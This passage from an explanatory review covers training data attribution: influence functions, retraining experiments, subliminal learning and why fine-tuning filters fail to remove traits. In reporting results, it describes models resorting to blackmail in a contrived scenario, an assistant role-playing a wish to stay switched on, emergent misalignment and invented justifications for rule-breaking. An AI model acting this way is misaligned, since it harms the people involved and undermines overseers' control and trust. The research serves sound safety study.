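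This is the best evidence for the log-odds repair, because it comes from retraining and from data that the researchers did not design. But the repaired score no longer estimates influence in the original sense, because training used cross-entropy. It is better treated as a way to find documents that matter when removed together. The second repair also requires choosing how many tokens to keep. The best number was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions, and a user who doesn't know the true source can't check which number works best.

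### Errors in methods that follow the training run

To test attribution methods that follow the training run, researchers measure an example's true effect by replaying the run with that example left out of one update. Deng and colleagues compared the methods' estimates with such replays and grouped the errors by cause: the formula's assumption of a different training procedure, its approximations, and rounding and other hardware effects.

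The most important mismatch came from applying a formula for plain gradient descent to models trained with AdamW. The table shows how well that formula and AdamW-influence ranked the true effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
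| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In a small network trained on handwritten digits, nearly all the error that remained after this correction came from treating the change in the weights as a straight line, and hardware effects were small.

Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of this error for each example without retraining. Its estimates correlated with the true errors at 0.83 to 0.89, so it could help users decide which scores to trust. For choosing training data, estimates of an example's effect over the next few steps often worked as well as or better than estimates of its effect at the end of training, because a shorter forecast accumulates less error.

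### Deleting, doubling and rewriting influential examples

Retraining can also show whether influence scores help developers change a model's behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four models with 1 to 7 billion weights, they used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by how much each was estimated to raise or lower the likelihood of abstention, then selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking.

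They then fine-tuned the models again after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their answers. They kept the order of the data fixed to limit chance differences. If the scores were right, abstention should have become more common after deleting examples that discouraged it or doubling the weight of examples that encouraged it. But both changes had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did no better than the same changes to random examples. Using larger or smaller weights did not help.

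Rewriting worked much better. Replacing the answers with abstentions made the models abstain more, and replacing them with attempts to answer made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

They found a similar pattern for refusing dangerous requests. The table gives a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model's scores on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Higher scores mean safer responses, and the score without any change was 0.841.

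| Change | Examples estimated to encourage refusal | Examples estimated to discourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |

Doubling the weight had the opposite of the predicted effect, but the differences were no larger than the difference caused by deleting random examples. The advantage of rewriting influential examples rather than random ones also varied between tests. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting examples estimated to encourage refusal so that they discouraged it lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, while rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.346.

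The scores apparently identify examples relevant to the behaviour but do not reliably distinguish those that encourage it from those that discourage it. In the abstention experiment, both ends of the ranking contained many questions that a model should decline. One example at the encouraging end asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer explained that she is fictional. One at the discouraging end asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the answer compared them anyway. A question like the second is a good place to teach abstention because the original answer did not abstain.

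Because rewriting replaces what the original examples teach, it does not test whether they caused the behaviour. Deletion does, but it failed here, although it had worked for facts in FTRACE-TREX. This is probably because a fact can depend on a few passages, whereas a great many examples affect when a model declines to answer, so removing 2.5% leaves most of their influence in place. Luo and colleagues also used ordinary cross-entropy gradients, and it is unknown whether the log-odds repair would have made deletion work better.

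### Whether the methods agree with one another

If several methods ranked the same examples highly, the choice of method would matter less. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods of four kinds. The methods use gradients, the model's own activations, a separate model that measures similarity of meaning, or counts of shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and applied every method to 1,000 random documents per model and dataset.

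Different kinds of methods mostly disagreed. The rankings from gradient methods and the separate similarity models had a correlation close to zero. The pattern was similar across models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Documents that BM25 ranked highly often shared a stock phrase from the instructions, while gradient methods tended to favour documents with a similar structure or kind of answer.

Schoenegger and Roth also measured how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Only methods of the same kind consistently exceeded 75%. Between different kinds, the only pairs above 65% combined a word-matching method with one of the separate similarity models.

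Even gradient methods often had low correlations with one another, although their pairwise choices were predictable. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that such methods can agree about pairs of documents without agreeing on the full ranking. A simpler explanation may be that the methods agree for some queries and reverse each other for others. Their test would not reveal this, because it fits a separate prediction rule for each query, and the rule can reverse the order. The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. If they order 75% of pairs the same way, the correlation is 0.5. If they order 75% the opposite way, it is −0.5, but the prediction is still right 75% of the time. A mix of such queries could therefore produce a high success rate with an average correlation near zero. These reversals would be a serious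 problem for anyone who needs to know whether an example helped or hurt.

Implementation details also affect the scores. *Under the Influence* compares versions of K-FAC that compress either the query's gradient or the gradient of each training sentence. Over 16 test pairs per property, the correlation between their scores was only 0.20 to 0.75. But the share of target sentences in the top ten was at most six percentage points lower with a compressed query than with the best version, so rankings that differ a lot overall can evidently be about equally useful at the top.

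### Uses that the evidence supports

The evidence best supports using attribution methods to produce a shortlist for a person to read. In the grammar tests, K-FAC reduced five million sentences to ten, of which three to nine had the right property, and many of the rest were related. It makes sense to run BM25 as well, since it takes very little compute and may find different texts, and to use log-odds gradients when searching for the source of a fact.

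Good evidence also supports using the scores to choose groups of documents to remove when the aim is to make a model lose specific facts. For broader behaviour, such as when to refuse, the evidence is against deletion, and rewriting the answers is more promising. In either case, a developer should retrain the model and measure the result, because the scores do not reliably predict how large the effect will be.

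The evidence does not yet support dividing credit or blame among individual documents. A method that ranks a true source below a thousand irrelevant texts could leave its author unpaid, and a different method might credit another author. A low score also does not show that a document had no effect, since the model may have learned it so well that its gradient almost vanished. It is risky to use the sign of a score to decide whether an example encouraged a behaviour, for the same reason that deletion failed in the abstention experiment.

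## What attribution has shown about facts, grammar, reasoning and traits

Attribution findings for large models are based mostly on influence scores, and retraining experiments on smaller models help show which findings to trust.

### Influence in models of up to 52 billion weights

Grosse and colleagues studied whether an AI assistant's reply depends on a few training passages or on many. On their scale, an influence of 1 means that training on one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. For the eight queries they plotted, values above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Each reply contained far more information than a passage with an influence of 1 would supply, so the model seems to have learned it from many passages. The influence was still uneven. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages (100,000 out of ten million) accounted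 for 12% to 52% of all the positive influence.

Low influence scores alone can't show whether a reply combines many different texts or repeats one text that the model saw many times. When Grosse and colleagues used six famous passages as queries, the top results always contained the exact text. The top result for Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families quoted it in full, yet its influence was only 0.009, probably because the model had learned the line from so many pages that one more copy would hardly matter. They also checked directly for copying by reading the training passages that best matched the words of the assistant's replies. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear cases.

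Second, they found that influence became more abstract as models grew, and not only for the reply about being shut down. In another query, a user proposed a deal between the assistant's "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules, and the assistant refused. For the model with 810 million weights, a highly influential passage was about parody and shared the phrase "race to the bottom" with the reply. For the model with 52 billion weights, a highly influential passage was about designing a robot's objectives so that the robot does no damage while exploring. Larger models also showed more influence between texts in different languages.

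The level of abstraction also varied between layers of the same model. For a query stating that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, passages that named the index had more influence in the lower and upper layers, while a general passage about economic indicators had more influence in the middle layers.

The researchers usually left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens because these often looked irrelevant, though they did not know whether such scores were errors. The published examples may therefore look more sensible than the full rankings. *Under the Influence* later gave some support to the finding about size. Larger models trained on more text drew more on related constructions when learning reflexive pronouns, but model size and the amount of text increased together.

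Third, influence depended on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented the fact "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and measured the influence of different ways of writing it. Rewordings kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the part about the presidency did not change what remained, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. For an English-to-Mandarin query, one passage had an influence of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first, close to the 0.020 of a passage in Mandarin only.

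They suggest that a model uses its lower layers to represent what it has read and its upper layers to work out what comes next. Training on a sentence that starts with "George Washington" changes how the lower layers represent the name, but learning to predict the name requires changing the upper layers.

Of the three findings, this one has the best support from later work, because Berglund and colleagues found the reversal curse by fine-tuning models. It does not always hold, though, since models in some experiments by Lampinen and colleagues answered reversed questions better than chance.

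### Facts

Chang and colleagues found that the passages scored as most influential for a fact often did not state it. The passages retrieved by BM25 stated the fact more often, but further training on them raised its probability less. Either the scores reflect something other than how the model originally learned the fact, or models learn facts partly from texts that don't state them. Retraining can help distinguish these possibilities.

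Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated short stretches of pretraining for two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They chose facts that a model first got right at the end of a stretch and continued to get right later. They then returned to the start of the stretch, replaced certain documents with unrelated ones, and retrained with the other documents in the same order. They ran each condition five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

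Replacing every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what always giving the most common answer would achieve. Replacing every document that mentioned either half prevented the model from learning the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so the replacements had not made the model worse overall. Moving documents that mentioned both halves to earlier in training helped the model learn the facts sooner, though not all of them.

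This supports the idea that documents mentioning only one half of a fact can matter. It doesn't show that each of them teaches the fact, since a model trained on text that rarely contains the word "Paris" will seldom give it as an answer to anything. Replacing all these documents also changed 17% to 44% of the training text, while replacing only those that mentioned both halves changed at most 5%. The model may also have learned part of a fact from documents used before the stretch began.

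The effect looks much larger than in *Under the Influence*, where overall accuracy on facts fell only slightly. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. In that study, the filtered model got wrong about 40% of the facts that the full Wikipedia model knew. It also got many facts right that the full model had missed, which kept the overall fall small.

For exam questions, which often don't name two entities, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched each question and its answer. They matched documents either by shared words, using BM25, or by similar meaning, using a separate neural network. The table shows accuracy on questions the model had originally learned during the stretch. Always choosing the most common answer would score 25% to 28%.

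| Questions | Model | Original documents | Without word matches | Without meaning matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

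Word matching did more damage in every row, which is good evidence that it finds documents the model learns from, not just ones that look relevant to a reader. The experiment did not include a gradient method, so it can't show whether influence functions would have worked better.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) went further, pretraining models on text in which software had replaced nearly all names of people, places and organisations with labels such as PERSON184. Without a passage to consult, a model with 3 billion weights correctly answered 3.8% of the questions in LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40.3% for a counterpart trained on the original text.

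Part of this fall was inevitable because the researchers also replaced the names in the test questions, and no model can name the capital of a country identified only by a label. The reading test SQuAD, which supplies a passage with each question, is more informative. The same model scored 53.9% on it, compared with 50.5% for the ordinary one, so learning to read a passage evidently doesn't require memorising facts about named people and places. However, the labels may have made the test easier by marking possible answers.

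### Reasoning

A web page that states the capital of Peru helps a model with one question, but a page that works through an equation could help it with every equation of that kind. Ruis and colleagues looked for this difference in models with 7 and 35 billion weights, using EK-FAC to compare factual and mathematical questions. Documents that demonstrated a procedure tended to influence many problems of the same kind. *Under the Influence* reports that supporting documents for factual questions ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

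The result for facts may reflect the method as much as the models. Ruis and colleagues searched a sample of the training text, which could have left out relevant documents. EK-FAC may also have ranked some documents too low because the model had learned them so well.

The finding about procedures is plausible and fits the more abstract influence that Grosse and colleagues saw in larger models. But problems of the same kind often share wording and layout, which can also make their rankings similar. A stronger test would be to retrain a model without the documents that demonstrate one procedure, then check whether it gets worse at new problems that need that procedure but stays as good at other kinds.

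### Grammar

This sort of test is feasible for grammar because small models can learn it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn a grammatical rule from sentences that don't contain the construction it is tested on. One pair of test sentences begins "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate" and ends in either "themselves" or "itself". The model has to match the pronoun with "patients" rather than the nearer noun, "couch". Direct evidence for this rule would have a similar clause between the subject and the pronoun. One of the most influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has no such clause and is therefore indirect evidence.

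The researchers trained five models with 67 million weights on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They then used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by their influence on

loss = −log σ(log p(correct sentence) − log p(incorrect sentence))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula gives more weight to pairs that the model finds difficult. If the two sentences are equally likely, the pair's weight is 0.5. If the correct one is ahead by 5 on the logarithmic scale, the weight is about 0.007.

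For each of 15 rules, they used hand-written filters to set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and retrained. Accuracy on new test pairs fell by 3 to 44 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, with a median of about 12 points. It fell more for every rule in all five models. Removing one rule's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on the other rules by a median of only 0.3 points, so these sentences helped mainly with the rule they were selected for.

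Dai and colleagues also found that the influential sentences shared grammatical structure with the rule more than they shared words with the test pairs. They met parts of the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, but their word-matching scores were only 15% to 33% higher. This complicates the idea that small models generalise mainly from wording. The choice of query may matter as much as model size, because subtracting the incorrect sentence removes much of the influence of shared words.

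Direct evidence made up at most 34% of any rule's 60,000 most influential sentences, and usually much less, but it could still be important. For the five rules with enough direct evidence, the researchers removed 60,000 such sentences, which did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. However, they chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones for their high influence scores, so the comparison is biased towards indirect evidence. They also did not check by hand how much direct evidence the filters had missed.

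Deleting 2.5% of the data lowered accuracy in the experiments by Dai and colleagues, whereas deleting the same share of fine-tuning examples had little effect on how often models declined to answer in those by Luo and colleagues. One likely reason is that Dai and colleagues retrained from scratch, while a fine-tuned model may already have learned to decline from other text. The models' knowledge of many grammatical rules was also fragile. Accuracy tended to fall most where the original models were least accurate, but there were exceptions. For example, the original models scored 82% on a rule about the word "only", yet removing its indirect evidence lowered accuracy by 42 points more than removing random sentences did.

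### Traits

Grosse and colleagues found that when an assistant plays a role, such as a computer that wants to stay switched on, the most influential training passages mainly describe or show similar behaviour. They concluded that the model was imitating these texts, not planning. Vetter and colleagues later traced the features that cause emergent misalignment to stories about villains, which also suggests imitation.

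A trait such as malice is harder to trace than a particular reply because no single answer defines it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that the usual query, the loss on a test answer, is a poor target because it adds up over all the words in the answer, most of which have little to do with the trait. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model recommends violent revenge but also mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. A training text about legal procedure makes some of those words more likely, so it can receive a high influence score without making the model any more malicious.

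Their alternative is to ask what strengthened the trait inside the model. They take a direction v among the activations that represents the trait, like the direction for unsafe advice that Mukherjee and colleagues found, and measure how far the activation a for the test answer points along it. The score of a training example z is then

(gradient of v · a) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on z)

Only the first factor differs from an ordinary influence function. For the answer about revenge, the ordinary method ranked groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and food as the most influential. With the new target, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

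To test the rankings, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights on four datasets. Half the examples in each were harmless, and the rest contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to maths problems. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had another language model score the answers for malice or sycophancy. Concept Influence generally changed these scores more than ordinary influence functions did. Training only on the top 10% to 20% of examples could also make a model more malicious than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the malice score rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100.

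Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues show that leaving out parts of the formula gives two much faster methods. If one ignores the curvature and how a change in the weights for one text affects the activations for another, the score depends only on how strongly the training example pushes activations along v. The projection difference estimates this as

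v · (activation for the training answer − activation for the model's own answer)

The vector filter drops the second activation, so the model doesn't have to generate its own answer. This saves time, but an example can then score highly even if it matches what the model would have generated anyway and so teaches it little.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples, excluding the curvature estimate |
|---|---|
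| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Vector filter | 57 s |

The fast methods worked well when the training examples resembled the trait, as extreme opinions do. On wrong maths answers, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to pick out the harmful half, presumably because an arithmetic mistake doesn't look malicious. Concept Influence was more reliable on these answers because it accounts for how training changes the weights.

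The researchers also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8. The vector filter was the best method on real data and took the least compute, though all the malice scores were so low that the differences between methods are small. Both fast methods need only the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a developer can use them to screen a dataset before training on it.

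## When the cause is spread across a whole dataset

Deleting influential training examples works best when a fairly small set of them causes a trait. Some traits have no such set, and the clearest cases come from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs.

### Subliminal learning

In a study that *Nature* published in April 2026, Cloud and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1, the teacher, to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy, the student, on the numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Code written by the teacher had the same effect. Numbers from a misaligned teacher made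 the student give harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. A filter that searches the training data for mentions of owls finds nothing to remove. An attribution method could rank the number sequences by influence, but if each contributes only a little, deleting the top few barely changes the preference.

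The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model. A regression with two weights shows why a shared starting point matters. The input (1, 1) stands for a question about favourite animals, and (1, 0) for a request for numbers. A model with weights (0, 0) outputs 0 for both. If its developer trains it to output 1 for the animal question, gradient descent moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), so this teacher now outputs 0.5 for the number request. A student that also starts at (0, 0) and learns to output 0.5 for the number request ends at (0.5, 0). Its output for the animal question rises from 0 to 0.5, although it never trained on that question.

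A student that starts at (1, −1) also outputs 0 for the animal question, but it outputs 1 for the number request. Learning the teacher's 0.5 moves it to (0.5, −1), where its output for the animal question is −0.5, so the same training data have moved its preference away from the teacher's. If the student and teacher share a starting point, the student's preference moves towards the teacher's for any number request that isn't at right angles to the animal question. If the request is at right angles, the preference doesn't move.

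### Learning a direction from numbers

Language models are not linear, so the regression only suggests an explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes more specifically that the student mostly learns a single steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations.

They mainly used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. The teacher was this model with a system prompt such as "You love cats", and the student was the same model after LoRA training on 10,000 of the teacher's number sequences. The researchers calculated two vectors from the activations for number requests:

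teacher vector = average of (activation with the cat prompt − activation with a neutral prompt)

student vector = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

The student always had the neutral prompt. Its vector grew closer in direction to the teacher's as training went on, whereas the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers.

Similar directions could be a side effect, so Blank and colleagues intervened on them. Adding the student vector to the original model made it favour cats without any fine-tuning. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the preference. They also intervened on the teacher while it wrote its numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost no preference when the teacher vector was removed, even though the teacher still had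 the cat prompt, but they did acquire it when the vector was added without the prompt.

These tests help explain how training on numbers can pass on a liking for cats. Adding the cat direction to a model makes it talk about cats, but also shifts which numbers it chooses. These shifts mean nothing to a reader and differ between models. Filtering removes any talk of cats but leaves the shifts in the numbers. The student can reduce its loss on those numbers by learning the direction, which also gives it the liking for cats. When the researchers steered a teacher with random directions, students learned those too, even though the directions had no recognisable effect on behaviour.

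The account also predicts which traits will pass to a student. Across 16 animals, the strength of the preference that students acquired correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the teacher vector could produce that preference in the original model. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, the vector had no effect and the students did not acquire the preference. The vector did work for peacocks, and students acquired that preference after ten passes through the data, though not after two.

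It also explains why the teacher and student usually have to match. Applying the vectors to Qwen made Qwen's own numbers easier to predict. But applying an OLMo model's vectors to OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, so learning those vectors would not have reduced the loss.

Earlier explanations focused on tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed that certain numbers are entangled with certain animals, so that making the number more likely also makes the animal more likely. But Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning continued when they left out entangled tokens. They traced the signal to a small share of positions, where teachers with different favourites would choose different next tokens. This finding is compatible with a steering vector, which may change the teacher's choice at those positions. The important tokens could then be rare within each sequence but spread over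 thousands of sequences.

Whether the student acquires the trait also depends on the optimiser. In these experiments, plain gradient descent reached a similar training loss to Adam, but the student did not acquire the trait. Blank and colleagues found that a small share of the LoRA weights had very large gradients, which dominated the updates and masked a weak but consistent push along the teacher vector. Adam scales down the steps for such weights. Subliminal learning also occurred when the researchers froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and used a uniform learning rate for the rest.

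This part of the account is the least settled. Other researchers have reported subliminal learning with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result, but Cloud and colleagues saw subliminal learning in small networks after a single step. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA did not transfer the preference in any of the three language models tested. The student vector reproduces only part of the preference in Qwen, and the results were less clear after ten passes through the data. The tests are good evidence that one direction accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it.

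### Traits that Gemini learned from its teacher

Favourite animals are an artificial test, but commercial models also learn from the outputs of other models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. An obvious remedy is to delete the fine-tuning answers that show an unwanted trait, but this often fails. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, investigates the reasons with three traits:

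- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- Blackmail: the model resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.

Gemini 3 Flash had all three traits after supervised fine-tuning, while the open model Olmo 3 did not. To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and varied which model had written the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with the original Olmo answers, which came from two other models. Tests with answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also suggested that the traits depended on which model wrote the answers, since students tended to score higher on a trait when their teacher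 did.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, whichever model answered them, so it probably depends on something in Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts or in the answers to them. Pretraining seems to contribute too, because Gemini scored higher than Olmo after training on the same Olmo data.

The researchers then looked for the prompts behind the other two traits. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest produced date confusion, and doing the reverse removed it. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts for which either answer involved role-play. But when the researchers dropped either set of prompts and kept Gemini's answers for the rest, the corresponding trait hardly changed.

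Blackmail was easier to transfer than date confusion. Almost every set of Gemini answers that the researchers added to the Olmo data increased blackmail, including a set of answers to just 89 safety-dataset prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused. Gemini may blackmail in the test because it tends to treat situations as role-play, which could explain why it learns the behaviour from answers that contain no blackmail. Olmo almost never noticed that it could blackmail anyone, so differences in capability complicate the comparison. But Gemini trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Gemini versions, and was the least likely to take it.

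### Why deletion fails and replacement works

Google DeepMind set out seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The table compares them with the results for date confusion and blackmail.

| Possible reason | What the results suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| The student learns the trait subliminally | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
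| The model learns that it is Gemini and acts as pretraining texts portray Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The remaining answers still imply an assistant with the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, because changing only the answers removed the traits |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers are | Unlikely, for the same reason |
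| Pretraining has fixed the trait | Unlikely, because other teachers' answers removed it |

The fourth reason is a version of the persona selection model. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which they took as mild support for this explanation. But the same rise would occur if many mild examples each added a little.

The replacement results are hard to explain with the simplest persona account. If the model inferred one character from all its training data, replacing 7% of the answers should have made little difference, since the other 93% would still have pointed to Gemini. The model must have treated questions about dates partly as a separate case. This would make sense if behaviour spreads between similar prompts. Training answers about dates would then largely determine how the model handles dates, and if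 they were missing, the model would extend what it learned from answers to the most similar remaining questions, which also came from Gemini.

Suppose the polite cooking model's training data also include a hundred polite answers about tax, and its developer wants plain answers on that subject. Deleting the tax answers leaves three thousand polite cooking answers and no examples of tax being treated differently. Rewriting the tax answers in a plain style provides those examples. Luo and colleagues found the same difference between deleting and rewriting when they tried to change how often models declined to answer.

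Replacing the 734 answers about dates therefore shows that they can control the trait, but deleting them shows that the trait does not depend on them, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are its source.

### When traits pass to a student

Conmy repeated parts of this work with open models. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, summarises the finding that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship can pass from teacher to student, even after researchers remove the documents that obviously show the trait.

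In the blackmail experiment, a Nemotron chat model was trained on a Gemma model's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, and its blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Dropping the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26%. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with those of a model that rarely blackmailed cut it to 9%. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, since the teacher and student models came from different companies. But a smaller Qwen model trained on the same kind of data almost never blackmailed, so the trait doesn't pass to every student.

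Conmy also trained a small pretrained Llama model on a Qwen model's answers. The Llama model then denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test on subjects that China censors, up from about 1% before training. Conmy had removed the only four of the 20,000 answers that touched on such subjects before training.

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found no such effect in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. They trained a student model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on financial reasoning from a Chinese teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They work for CTGT, which uses the report to promote its own distilled models for finance and so has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of distillation is safe.

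They tested for censorship with matched pairs of questions. One pair asked about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from other companies rated how censored each answer was, from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs about politics, the teacher's answers scored 45 points higher for the Chinese subject than for its match. The student's gap was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 after, a difference that was not statistically significant.

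CTGT published its questions, code and models, so others can check the result. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Conmy's result. Financial reasoning rarely involves sensitive subjects, so it reveals little about how a teacher model responds to them, whereas Conmy's prompts covered many kinds of request. GPT-OSS-120B had already learned how to answer political questions, while Conmy's Llama student had only been pretrained and had to learn how to act as an assistant from the Qwen answers. CTGT's experiment suggests that narrow distillation into a finished chat model can avoid transferring censorship, but it doesn't show that general distillation would.

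The trait can also be a way of reasoning. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026), the teacher model had learned to favour gambles and sometimes invented justifications for breaking a rule against them. Student models from three families picked up the habit. This could happen even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice, so a filter for rule-breaking answers would have had nothing to remove.

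### Attribution without a small set of causes

If filters fail only because they miss the responsible documents, better methods for finding those documents might solve the problem. Rosser, Lee and colleagues, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested this with a small version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning, using LoRA and about 25,000 documents. They chose seven behaviours that became more common during training, such as presenting both sides of an issue, using bold type, and telling users that their feelings are valid.

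For each behaviour, they ranked the documents with EK-FAC, with methods based on activations, and with a language model that read each document and judged its likely influence. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. Except for refusing harmful requests, this rarely worked better than removing documents at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" alongside a word such as "feelings", but removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training text did not reduce the share of answers with bold type either.

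The methods did work when the cause was known and concentrated in part of the data. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to remove half of the documents. The probe in the table is a simple classifier that scores a document by the model's activations on it.

| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
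|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge's task was easy because risky financial advice is obvious to a reader. It is less clear why activation similarity reduced misalignment more than EK-FAC did while removing slightly fewer of the risky examples. Activation similarity may have found the more harmful ones, or the difference may be due to chance.

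The failure on ordinary behaviours therefore seems to come from the behaviours themselves, not just from weak methods. When Rosser, Lee and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on programming problems, most of the behaviours still appeared, though bold type and remarks about feelings were less common. The model had already learned from instructions and reasoning in the last part of pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, starting its reasoning with "Okay," brought several of the behaviours close to their later level. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model act more consistently as an assistant, and the behaviours came with that role. Almost any set of assistant-like documents could have had this effect, so even an exact method such as MAGIC would give each document a very low influence score.

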